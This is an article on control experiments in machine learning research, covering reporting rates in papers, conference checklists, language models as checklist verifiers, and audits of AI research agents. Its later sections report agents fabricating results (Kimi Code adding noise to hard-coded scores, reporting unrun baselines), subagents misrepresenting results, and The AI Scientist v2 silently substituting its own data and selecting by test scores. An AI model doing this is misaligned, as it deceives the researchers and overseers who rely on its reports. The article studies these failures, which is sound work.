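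None of these checks tests a causal claim. If a new model beats the current one, the company can release it without knowing whether the gain came from a new layer or from another month of data. Researchers who want to credit the layer in a paper need an ablation. The invented pneumonia scans would also pass every schema check, because each hospital's mark is a normal part of its images. Scoring each hospital separately could expose the shortcut, but someone would have to think of slicing the data by hospital. Within one hospital the mark is always the same, so a classifier that relied on it alone could do no better than always giving that hospital's most common answer.

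Data checks require no training runs. In tests by Schelter and colleagues, calculating statistics on a dataset of up to 120 million records took less than a minute. Comparing a new model with the current one takes one pass through the test data per model, and comparing them on slices of that data requires no further passes if the team has saved the predictions. Testing whether every feature is useful takes more compute, because each feature needs its own ablation.

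## How often published papers report these controls, and what checklists changed

Many controls take little computation, but researchers may still not run them. The usual way to find out is to count how many papers report them, which misses any control that a team ran but left out of the paper.

### Counts from published papers

Bajgar and colleagues, who proposed Boo-n, searched every paper from ICLR 2017, a leading machine learning conference, for terms such as "p-value", "t-test" and "ANOVA". Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, had reviewers read papers from NeurIPS 2017, another leading conference, then called NIPS. Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, looked for mistakes rather than controls in papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs.

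| Review | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajgar and colleagues | 194 papers, ICLR 2017 | Text search | 11 used a term from hypothesis testing, and 11 contained "confidence interval" |
| Király and colleagues | 121 papers, NIPS 2017 | Two readers per paper, and a third if they disagreed | 55% included a state-of-the-art baseline, 32% gave confidence intervals, 9% gave a score for guessing, and 3% formally tested the difference between methods |
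| Shepperd and colleagues | 49 papers, 2000 to 2018 | Arithmetic checks, and a check for uncorrected multiple tests | 22 contained demonstrable errors |

A text search misses a paper that reports "82 ± 3" without any of the listed terms, and it counts a paper that mentions p-values only to criticise them. Human readers notice intervals in tables, which is probably why Király and colleagues found them in 32% of papers and the ICLR search found them in only about 6%. But Bajgar and colleagues also looked at the papers on one reading test, the Children's Book Test. None of the more than ten papers used a statistical test or a confidence interval, and most reported only their best model, without mentioning how many had been trained.

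None of the papers with confidence intervals that Király and colleagues read explained how the intervals were calculated. This matters because "±" can mean several things. If ten runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, a table could correctly show ±2 (the standard deviation), ±0.6 (the standard error) or ±1.4 (a 95% interval).

Omitting the score for guessing is a serious problem when the classes are unequal, as in a collection where nine out of ten scans are healthy. It matters less with ten equally common classes, because readers can work out that guessing scores 10%.

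Király and colleagues left out papers whose methods were only for images, time series or other non-tabular data, so their percentages may not hold for deep learning. None of the three reviews looked for shuffled labels, ablations or scans for duplicates. All three reviews cover papers from 2018 or earlier, and habits may have changed since.

### Errors that show up in the arithmetic

Most of the errors Shepperd and colleagues found were sets of numbers that couldn't all be true. Suppose a team tests a classifier on 100 program files, 20 of them faulty, and reports a recall of 0.8 (it found 80% of the faulty files) and a precision of 0.5 (half the files it flagged were faulty). The classifier must have flagged 16 faulty files and 16 sound ones. That leaves 4 faulty and 64 sound files unflagged, so it was right about 80 of the 100 files. If the paper reports an accuracy of 90%, at least one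 of the figures is wrong, and a program can detect this without the data or the code.

The 49 papers contained 2,456 results, of which 715 lacked enough detail to check. Of the rest, 262 (15%) broke at least one rule of this kind. These inconsistent results came from 16 papers.

The other errors were statistical. Twelve papers ran more than one significance test, and seven of them did not properly correct for multiple testing. The median number of tests per paper was 100. If there were no real differences, 100 tests at the usual 0.05 threshold would produce about five "significant" results.

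Nobody knows how many of the 22 papers reached a wrong conclusion, because a mistyped digit fails the checks just as a real bug does. Shepperd and colleagues cite a similar study by Nuijten and colleagues, in which half of the psychology papers contained an inconsistent p-value, but only 12% had an error large enough that it might have changed a statistical conclusion. The 49 papers are also a convenience sample from one field, collected for a different review. On the other hand, the checks cover only two kinds of error, so they would miss leakage or a badly tuned baseline.

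### The first NeurIPS checklist

Conferences have tried to improve reporting with checklists. NeurIPS tested one on the final versions of its 2018 papers and made it compulsory for every submission in 2019. For each item, authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable". *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the results.

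In 36% of submissions, the authors answered that error bars were not applicable. Some of these were theoretical papers with no experiments, but in 89% of all submissions, the authors said they had described how they ran their experiments. So at least a quarter of submissions apparently had experiments for which the authors considered error bars not applicable.

The answers also weren't always accurate. About 40% of authors said they had provided code with their submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. The claims for the other 28.5% weren't necessarily false, since reviewers may have overlooked a link, and some authors may have meant that they would release the code later, as comments on a later checklist show.

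That year, NeurIPS also began expecting, but not requiring, code with accepted papers that presented a new algorithm. The share of final papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, but there was no comparison group, and code sharing may have been growing anyway. Reviewers reported that code was available in 5,298 cases, that they had looked at it in 2,255 and that it had helped them in 1,315.

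Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers. They are encouraged that reviewers who found the checklist useful gave higher scores, but reviewers who like a paper may also be more inclined to find its checklist useful.

### What 10,405 answers show

Conferences on natural language processing adopted a similar checklist in 2020. Authors had to fill it in, but they could answer "no" to any item. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Smith and Dodge had helped create the checklist.

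Eight of ten items, including summary statistics such as means and error bars, were more common in the checklist answers for accepted papers than in an earlier study, in which people had read 50 papers from 2018. However, the earlier figures come from those readers, and the later ones from the authors' own answers. If an item rose from 40% to 60%, but only 71.5% of the "yes" answers were accurate, as with code at NeurIPS, the true later figure would be 43%. With a sample of 50 papers, the earlier figure of 40% would also have a 95% interval from about 26% to 54%. A rise of that size could therefore be nearly all overstatement and sampling error. The rates also barely changed from one conference to the next, so if the checklist did help, its effect had levelled off by the end of 2020.

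Changes in a checklist item's wording could affect the share of "yes" answers more than changes in the papers. At two of the four conferences, the item on summary statistics covered how performance varied with the number of tuning trials. At the other two, any mean, variance or error bar was enough. When the wording changed between the 2020 and 2021 meetings of one conference, the share of "yes" answers shifted by 27.3 percentage points. Across all four conferences, fewer than half of the submissions had a "yes" for this item.

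In 664 submissions, or 6.4%, every checklist answer was "yes". Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked everything to get through the form quickly. Depending on the conference, the acceptance rate for these submissions was 3.3 to 9.9 percentage points below the average, although papers with more "yes" answers otherwise tended to be accepted more often. The lower rate suggests that reviewers judged the papers themselves rather than the checklist answers.

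When papers were grouped by their number of "yes" answers, that number explained 53% of the variation in acceptance rates between groups (r² = 0.53). It would be a much weaker predictor of whether a single paper is accepted, because averaging within groups removes most of the differences between individual papers.

A link to code had the strongest association with reviewers' ratings of a paper's reproducibility. On a scale from 1 to 5, papers with a link scored 0.30 points higher than papers without one, but the two groups had nearly the same acceptance rate.

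None of this shows that the checklist, or the information it prompted authors to include, caused better reviews. A careful team is likely to report more and also do better research. Reviewers could see the checklist answers, so a tick may have raised a paper's reproducibility score directly. The type of paper matters too. Submissions with newly collected data had an acceptance rate 5.1 percentage points lower than the rest, and describing how the data was collected did not eliminate the difference.

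A conference could separate these explanations by giving the checklist to a random half of its authors. Readers who don't know which authors received it could then check the papers for the information. Such evidence seems scarce. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 papers on reproducibility and related problems published since 2017, and also found many opinion pieces that proposed remedies without evidence that they worked.

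The language-processing checklist also has little to do with control experiments. Its 19 items cover topics such as the computing equipment, the range of settings tried, the number of training runs and the data split. None is about shuffled labels, ablations, duplicates or whether the baseline was tuned as much as the new method. A team that had trained on its test data could still truthfully answer "yes" to every item.

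### Whether rules on error bars help

In 2021, NeurIPS introduced a checklist on which it asked authors whether they had reported error bars. It has since added detailed guidance. For example, authors should say so if their error bars show one standard deviation. If they haven't checked that the errors are normally distributed, they should preferably describe error bars as two standard deviations rather than as a 96% confidence interval.

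Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, argues that statistical rules like these hold the field back. Error bars measure sampling error, and he thinks systematic errors matter more. He also argues that machine learning has advanced with little help from significance tests, because researchers compete on the same benchmarks and share data and code, so anyone who doubts a method can run it. He would drop the statistical rules and push for openness in code, data and models.

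Jessica Hullman (2025), whose post Recht was answering, argues in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* that authors should show how uncertain their claims are, because they usually imply that a new method is better in general and should replace the old one. She would object less if they claimed only that it had won in a couple of set-ups. She accepts that significance tests aren't the solution and that later researchers often expose cherry-picked results, but she doesn't think this excuses authors from reporting uncertainty. One commenter replied that overgeneralising is itself a systematic error, which error bars don't measure.

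Recht is probably right that systematic errors are the greater danger. Error bars wouldn't have exposed the block design in the EEG study or the related proteins in PDBbind, because both errors affected every run. But sampling error can also create a false result, as it probably did with the Open-RS models' gains on AIME. Readers could have noticed that problem if the original work had included error bars.

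Running the released code isn't enough to validate a result either. The EEG network's code reproduced its high score, but only further experiments showed what the score meant. Having the code made some of those experiments much easier, so releasing code and running controls work best together. Rerunning the code is also a poor substitute for error bars when a single training run takes hundreds of processor-hours.

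A paper can satisfy a checklist that requires error bars even if its error bars are wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals with Fewer than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer et al., 2025) shows that the usual standard error formula and other methods based on the central limit theorem tend to give error bars that are far too small on small benchmarks.

Gelman (2025), in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, also finds the NeurIPS form absurdly detailed and too concerned with statistical significance. But he considers this a fault of that checklist, not of statistics, and thinks checklists can be useful if their contents are good. He would hold compulsory steps to a higher standard than optional ones. For instance, he values preregistration, in which researchers write down their analysis before seeing the results, but he wouldn't require it.

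The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge will be an official track of NeurIPS 2026, as an experiment, according to the conference's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. Researchers can submit successful or failed reproductions, as well as studies of AI tools that replicate papers. The organisers strongly recommend sharing code but do not require it.

### Language models as checklist verifiers

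Comparing a checklist with the paper takes time that reviewers often don't have, and a language model could do some of this work. NeurIPS tried one as a checklist assistant in 2024. *Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field* (Opritoiu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, reports that authors could satisfy the assistant with invented justifications that it failed to check.

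Opritoiu tested Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash on 76 accepted NeurIPS papers and compared its answers with those of human readers. Opritoiu also tested whether the model could predict what happened when researchers in the Reproducibility Challenge tried to reproduce 40 papers.

| What the model had to judge | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Whether the paper described its experimental settings | 73 of 76 (96%) |
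| Whether it described the computing resources | 61 of 76 (80%) |
| Whether code and data were available | 60 of 76 (79%) |
| Whether reproducibility was strong, partial or weak on paper | 45 of 76 (59%) |
| What happened in a real attempt at reproduction | 14 of 40 (35%) |

The first three scores are hard to judge without the score of a program that always answers "yes". The last score is the most informative, because people had tried to reproduce those papers. The model was far too optimistic, rating the risk of trouble with the code or software environment much lower than the human assessment did for 26 of the 40 papers. This isn't surprising, since the model read only the paper, which doesn't show whether the code crashes.

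Opritoiu also planted false checklist answers as a positive control for the verifier. In ten cases, the checklist claimed a link to code that did not exist, and the model took its evidence from the checklist in eight. In another ten, the checklist wrongly claimed that the paper described its computing resources, and the model took its evidence from the checklist in five. In the last ten, the claims were true, and the model quoted the paper itself every time.

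The model still consulted the authors' answers after a warning in capital letters not to trust them, though the warning made its justifications more critical. With the warning, it was right in 24 of the 30 cases. That score overstates how well it detected false answers, because accepting every answer would also have been right in the ten truthful cases. If the model got all ten of those right, it got only 14 of the 20 false ones right. The only reliable remedy was to delete the checklist from the file before giving it to the model.

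*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers* (Wielinga, 2026), another Delft bachelor's thesis, did this from the start. Wielinga gave the same model about 80 NeurIPS 2024 papers and had it fill in all 16 items of the form. The model did best on items that usually have their own section, such as the experimental set-up or the assumptions behind a proof. Its accuracy was about 65% on broader impacts and 47% on the licences of existing data and code. It often answered "no" on broader impacts because no section had that heading, even when the authors discussed the subject elsewhere. Human readers also agreed with each other less on the more subjective items.

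The model sometimes answered "no" to the item on statistical significance because authors had put the details in a separate supplementary file, which it didn't receive. A conference could fix this by supplying every file. The two theses used the same model and came from the same student project, so they don't independently confirm each other. Other models may do better.

A check of this kind requires no training runs. Wielinga used a free service that allowed up to 20 requests a day, enough for 80 papers in four days at one request per paper. Such a check can catch a missing table of settings or a missing hardware description, but it will usually miss leakage or a weak baseline, because a paper can describe a faulty experiment completely. Recomputing accuracy from precision and recall takes even less computation and can expose a wrong number in a fully reported result.

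## Whether AI research agents run controls without being told

Operators of research agents can save every command, script and log, which provides more evidence than a published paper does. A direct study would give agents research questions without mentioning baselines, ablations, seeds or shuffled labels. People would read the code and logs and record which suitable controls each agent ran. A second group of agents would get the same questions plus an instruction to run controls. Comparing the groups would help show whether agents can't run controls or can but do so only when told.

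Five studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant, but none measured whether agents run controls without being told. Some gave the agents instructions about controls, and others measured the quality of the reasoning or of the finished paper.

### 117 papers by three agents

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write complete papers using a simple set-up called ResearchArena. They tested three coding agents: Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (running K2.5). Each agent received the name of a field, such as computer vision or compiler optimisation, and chose its own research question. Three attempts per agent in each of 13 fields produced 117 papers. Two of the researchers then compared each paper with its code, logs and results.

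This is the right way to look for missing controls, but the agents had been told to run controls. Their written guidelines required at least two baselines, one of them strong or recent, tuned with as much effort as the agent's own method. Agents also had to plan an ablation for each new component before running any experiments, so if one left out an ablation, it did so despite instructions. The guidelines also told them to avoid leakage and use the test set only once, and listed statistical tests as part of the plan.

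The guidelines told agents to fix one random seed and use it for every method, so an agent that ran only one seed may have been following instructions.

Zhang and colleagues judged 58 of the papers (49.6%) to be underpowered. These papers used, for example, one small dataset, one model size or one seed where a reader would expect several. The category also includes self-described pilot studies. Because the figure combines all these cases, it doesn't measure the share of papers that lacked repeated seeds.

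In 28 papers (23.9%), the experiments didn't match the plan or the finished paper. Some agents planned a baseline but never coded it, or planned an ablation but never ran it. The 23.9% figure doesn't count controls the agent never planned, so an agent could avoid a mismatch by planning very little.

All three agents also tended to choose older baselines, even when they discussed newer ones in the same paper. One Claude Code paper on data cleaning closely resembled existing work, ShapleyPipe, but didn't cite it or compare results with it. Requiring two baselines therefore does not ensure that an agent includes the most important one.

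### Differences between the agents

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments planned per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Hours per paper | 13.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| Underpowered papers | 25.6% | 41.0% | 82.1% |
| Experiments that didn't match the plan | 17.9% | 20.5% | 33.3% |
| Results or settings that didn't match the artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |

Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time on them. In one paper, its code generated "results" by adding random noise to hard-coded benchmark scores. It also reported baselines it had never run, and anyone counting controls from the papers alone would have credited it with them. Codex had few mismatches between what it reported and what it ran, but it planned less than half as many experiments as Kimi Code and often presented its work as a pilot.

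With 39 papers per agent, chance can't plausibly explain Kimi Code's much higher share of underpowered papers. The differences in keeping to the plan are less certain, because the gap of 15.4 percentage points between Claude Code and Kimi Code has a 95% interval from about −4 to 34.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a shortage of computing power explained the weak experiments. They reran Codex in the eight fields that need graphics processors, using eight H100s instead of one slower A6000, on a matched budget. Three AI reviewers with access to the code and logs scored the papers from 0 to 10. The average was 4.26 with the H100s and 4.50 with the A6000. Scores rose in three fields, fell in four and stayed the same in one, so the drop could be noise, but there is no sign that better hardware helped. The test covered only Codex, the agent that planned the fewest experiments, and it compared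 overall review scores, not the number of controls.

### Evidence gathered and ignored

Running a control is useless if the agent ignores the result. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) looked for agents ignoring results in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific areas. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as which ions a solution contained. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120b.

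Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each step in the record of a run, called a trace, as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, and marked which steps depended on which. For example, an agent might suspect that a solution contains silver and add chloride, which should produce a white solid. If no solid appears and the agent drops the idea, the links run from the hypothesis through the test and the evidence to the update. If the agent instead carries on as though silver were present, nothing links the evidence to any later step.

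| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and didn't use it | 68% |
| The agent made a claim and didn't test it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief after evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The problem may be smaller than the first figure suggests, because a long trace gives an agent many chances to ignore a result. If an agent overlooked 5% of its results at random, a trace with 20 results would have a 64% chance of containing at least one overlooked result. The rate was also highest, at 82%, in tasks that followed a known procedure. Many results in such tasks may only confirm that a step has finished, and ignoring those does little harm.

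Untested claims are more relevant to controls, because the agent accepts an explanation without running the test that could rule it out. They appeared in 63% of traces on the tasks that required hypotheses. Only one of the eight areas was machine learning, so the 63% is not a count of missing baselines or ablations. The rates also depend on labels from one of the three models under test.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that changing the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, can't fix these habits. In their statistical model of task success, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. But they compared only two general-purpose scaffolds, so the comparison doesn't show whether an explicit instruction to run a control would help.

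In another experiment, agents received part of an earlier successful run to continue from. One or two steps improved performance on procedural tasks, but on the harder tasks agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run. A few examples of good practice may therefore not be enough to make an agent continue in the same way.

### Two questions judged by the original authors

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left more of the experimental design to the agents. They took the research questions from two unpublished conference submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. An author of each original submission then reviewed the agent's paper. The researchers call this arrangement a shadow evaluation. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and further credit for GPUs. The reviewers rejected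 both agents' papers.

These agents also had some prompting. They were told that reviewers would use a conference review form and instructed to get feedback from other AI systems as they worked.

One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The agent trained models on text with a trait such as cheerfulness and treated the resulting change in the weights as a direction for that trait. As a negative control, it compared these directions with random ones. David Africa, the reviewer, pointed out that it also needed a control model trained on general instructions. Random directions are a weak comparison because any two are nearly orthogonal when there are billions of weights. Training runs might change the weights in similar ways whatever text they use, and the missing control would have measured that similarity.

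Africa also questioned how the agent measured traits. The agent trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list for that trait. A model could score well by picking up only the vocabulary.

The same run shows that an agent can carry out a control and report a result that goes against its own method. After an AI reviewer rejected an early draft, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own. This overturned the paper's main claim, and the final version acknowledged that the agent's method was no better than the rival when both had equal budgets.

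The other question was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate before anyone knows the right answers for the new data. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "proof by example". In his experience, these particular signals do fail, so he objected to the general conclusion.

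The agent claimed that its own simpler detector beat two existing ones, including D3M. But it had written its own version of D3M, although the original code is public. Nguyen asked whether the two versions performed equally well. Checking this is the first step in rerunning any baseline, and without it the agent may have beaten only a poor copy of D3M.

Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small experiments. A positive control with a planted effect would have shown whether those experiments could detect one. Cost didn't stop them from running one, since both finished with more than half of their language model budget unspent.

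The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, including the hand-picked traits and the rewritten baselines. In response, the agents sometimes ran the experiments that the reviews called for, but more often they narrowed their claims and added caveats.

A direct instruction did seem to help with one kind of check. The main agents were told to double-check the work of their subordinate agents. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misrepresented a result, and in all five the main agent had caught it. They also found no sign that the final papers hid or misrepresented experiments.

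To see whether the problems came from one model or its software, the researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and again ended with underpowered experiments. It did find a dataset with a real change to test its detector on, whereas the earlier agent had relied mainly on artificial changes. These results show how specific controls went missing, but they can't establish how often this happens, because they cover only two research questions and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers.

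### Baselines that change during coding

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research at Lossfunk, an AI lab. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the work and Claude Code carried it out. Three of the four failed. The planning instructions required each hypothesis to come with datasets, baselines and measures of success, so the attempts don't show whether the agents would run controls without being told.

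Their report shows how a planned baseline can go wrong before anyone runs it. In one project, the coding agent made an error while implementing Dreamer, an established method meant to be the baseline, and kept simplifying the program instead of finding the cause. In another, it ran into computing limits after only 1% of the planned training steps and replaced the proposed method with a simpler one. During long sessions, the agent also made up new settings for baselines instead of using those in the plan, which can make a comparison unfair.

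The fourth attempt led to a paper on detecting prompts that make chatbots ignore their safety rules. It was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required first authors to be AI systems. The human reviewer found the work technically sound but noted that most of its comparisons were with simple baselines. The paper also passed the conference's code audit, but checking that code matches a paper does not reveal whether both omit the strongest baseline.

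### Experimental design with the method supplied

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a narrower skill with 461 tasks taken from 51 published AI papers. It gave agents a research question, an outline of the method and some of the code, and asked them to design, run and interpret the experiment. The best combination of agent and model met 20.6% of the design criteria on average. No combination completed more than 0.5% of the tasks correctly from start to finish.

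Incomplete or misclassified design variables were the most common design error, with a prevalence of 16.1%. A design variable is something the experimenter changes or holds constant. If a team compares two optimizers but also changes the amount of training data, it can't tell which change caused a difference in the results, so its control has failed.

This is weak evidence about unprompted controls, because the agents already had an outline of the method. They also had at most 40 minutes per task and used models from early 2025 or before, which are far behind current ones. An agent could also have lost credit for adding a sensible control missing from the original paper, because a language model compared each design with the published experiment, and Kon and colleagues list irrelevant additions as a type of error.

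### Whether human authors do better

Zhang and colleagues compared agents with people by using an automatic reviewer, which reads only the manuscript, to score 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 out of 10, between the averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) human papers. These close scores are weak evidence that the agent's papers are as good as people's, because the automatic reviewer hardly separates good papers from bad ones. It scored the accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than the rejected ones, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points higher.

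The researchers also turned the automatic reviewer's written comments into accept-or-reject decisions. By that measure, the reviewer accepted 41% of Claude Code's papers and 52% of the human papers that ICLR had rejected. Claude Code therefore matches people on one measure and trails them on another, and the reviewer can't check whether anyone ran the reported controls.

When reviewers could also see the artifacts, average scores fell by between 0.42 and 0.86 points, depending on the agent. But these reviewers never saw the human authors' code and logs, and human papers might also have lost points if they had. The two sets of scores also came from different reviewers, because three agents replaced the automatic reviewer. Those agents' average scores for the same 117 papers ranged from 2.89 to 5.69. A cleaner test would have the same reviewers score every paper, human and AI, once with the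 artifacts and once without.

Counts from human papers don't settle the matter either. Only 55% of the NIPS 2017 papers that Király and colleagues read included a state-of-the-art baseline, so human researchers also choose weak baselines. But those papers had already passed review, while the 117 agent papers include every attempt. The standards also differ, because Zhang and colleagues could mark a paper as underpowered for having one dataset or one seed, a category Király and colleagues did not use.

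The shadow evaluations come closer to a matched comparison, because people and agents worked on the same questions. However, the human authors had months while the agents had six days, and the human authors reviewed only the agents' papers. Nobody listed the controls in both versions.

Kimi Code invented results, which is very probably worse than normal human practice. Claude Code and Codex left out important controls, sometimes after explicit instructions to run them, but the evidence doesn't show whether they leave out controls more often than people do.

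### What a direct comparison would take

Agents might omit a control because they can't identify which one is needed. GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the ablations in AblationBench's answer key, so this may be part of the problem. But an agent that can name an ablation when asked may still not run it without being told, and measuring that would require comparing agents that are told to run controls with agents that aren't.

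Such a study could be small. If unprompted agents run a suitable ablation in 30% of projects and prompted agents in 60%, about 40 independent projects in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ResearchArena's papers cost about $9 each, so 80 would cost about $720. Most of the expense would be people's time reading the code and logs, preferably without knowing which agents had received the instruction.

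## Controls run automatically on agents' results

When an agent leaves out a control, its operator can still run one. A program can repeat the agent's work on altered data, or a language model can look for errors in the agent's code and logs.

### Two hundred answers to one question

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, tested a coding agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, on yes-or-no questions about tables of data. One question was whether gender affects a bank's decision on a mortgage. The agent analysed the data and answered with a number from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The test has four steps:

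1. Run the agent 100 times on the real data, with small changes that shouldn't affect the answer. The program adds irrelevant columns, hides or shuffles the column names, or tells the agent beforehand that the answer is surely yes or surely no.
2. Shuffle every column separately, which destroys all relationships in the data, and run the agent another 100 times with the same small changes.
3. Apply the "Yes check". The agent passes if its average answer on the real data is significantly above 50.
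4. Apply the "Overlap check", which measures how similar the answers on real and shuffled data are.

The overlap is

∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx,

where f and g are the smoothed distributions of the answers on real and shuffled data. It is 0 if the two distributions have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical, and the agent passes if it is below 0.2. Suppose that 70% of the answers on real data are yes, 20% are unsure and 10% are no, compared with 5%, 15% and 80% on shuffled data. Adding up the smaller share in each category gives 5 + 15 + 10 = 30%, an overlap of 0.30. This agent would probably pass the Yes check but fail the Overlap check.

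To test the checks, Rewolinski's team replaced the outcome in each of 11 datasets with an artificial one that the other columns explained to a known degree. When the columns explained nothing, every dataset failed both checks, as it should. When they explained 1% or 10% of the outcome's variation, the answers generally rose and the overlap fell. Answers fell for two questions that asked about an effect in one direction when the data showed the opposite.

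On the real outcomes, five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check. The table gives some examples.

| Question | Average answer, shuffled data | Average answer, real data | Overlap | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get better ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.00 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.10 | Both |
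| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.28 | Yes check |
| Do people take hurricanes with feminine names less seriously? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does children's copying of others vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.84 | Neither |

A yes was therefore not well supported in six of the 11 datasets, but in five of those six the agent's average answer was already no. The risk is mainly to people who run the agent only once, because a single run could produce a yes on any of the datasets.

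Rewolinski and colleagues interpret the school result as a sign that the agent's "yes" may not be grounded in the data. But the agent's average answer rose from 17.3 on shuffled data to 55.8 on real data, so it was clearly responding to some difference between them. The overlap between the two sets of answers more likely comes from variation between runs on the real data, where the standard deviation was 19.9.

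For eight datasets, five to ten runs nearly always led to the same verdict as 100. The verdict for the mortgage dataset stopped changing only near 100 runs, the most the researchers tried, so more runs might have changed it again.

The agent sometimes answered yes even on shuffled data. In one run, it found that 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had affairs, with a p-value of 0.78. It then answered 80 when asked whether having children reduces affairs. In other runs, it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

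Asking an agent how stable a conclusion is doesn't replace the checks. A second agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 similar analyses would give a more positive answer. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual share on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. Most of its estimates were between 30 and 70, regardless of the actual share.

The control reran the whole agent, not just its final script, so it included the agent's choice of method. However, shuffling every column separately can produce implausible rows, such as a 20-year-old who has been married for 30 years, and the agent could detect that the table is artificial. Shuffling only the outcome would keep the relationships among the other columns intact.

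### Flipped labels and reversed test scores

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) used a control with a known maximum score to test Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that plan experiments, run them and write papers. The systems had to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes, a task the researchers invented so that no model could have seen it in training. The researchers limited the maximum score by secretly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels at random.

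With 20% of the labels flipped, a classifier that has learned the rule perfectly will match 80% of them. It can't predict which labels were flipped, so a score well above 80% suggests that it had access to the test labels.

Four of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs were far above the limit. Two reported 100% with 20% of the labels flipped, and two reported 97.5% and 100% with 30% flipped. But Luo and colleagues found no sign that the system had looked at the test labels. It had used only part of the data or generated its own, and sometimes didn't mention this in its papers. Using part of the data can't easily explain a score of 100%, because even with only 100 test strings and 20% of labels flipped, the chance that none of the strings has a flipped label is 0.8^100, or about one in five billion. The system probably generated new strings with correct labels.

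The control therefore exposed a real error, though not the one it was meant to detect, and someone had to read the code to identify it. The control can also miss leaks when results are weak. Seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored between 49.8% and 53.6%, about the same as guessing. A leak that raised one of those scores to 65% would not have crossed the limit.

These systems used models that are now old, but *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with The AI Scientist v2, which often built its methods on synthetic data although it had been given real data.

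Luo's team also tested how the two systems choose which experiment to pursue or report. They took five candidates from a project, ranked in the same order by training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score. A system that chose by validation score, as it should, would make the same choice as before.

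| | Chose the best on validation | Chose the worst on validation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original scores | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original scores | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

Both systems chose partly on test scores, which inflates the results they report. This control requires no training because it changes only the numbers given to the system when it chooses.

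Shuffling a list can reveal an arbitrary choice just as easily. When the researchers gave Agent Laboratory 20 benchmarks in random order and asked it to choose four, it took the first four in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice.

### What a language model finds in the logs

Luo and his co-authors then had Gemini 2.5 Flash audit projects for four faults: poor choice of benchmark, leakage, misuse of metrics, and selective reporting. For each fault they used 200 projects, half of which had it. The model was right 51% of the time when it was given only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it was also given the logs and code.

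With everything available, the audit detected 78% of the faults but also flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a given fault, the audit would flag about 78 of them and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. The researchers planted the leakage and metric faults by editing code and logs, and natural faults may be harder to recognise.

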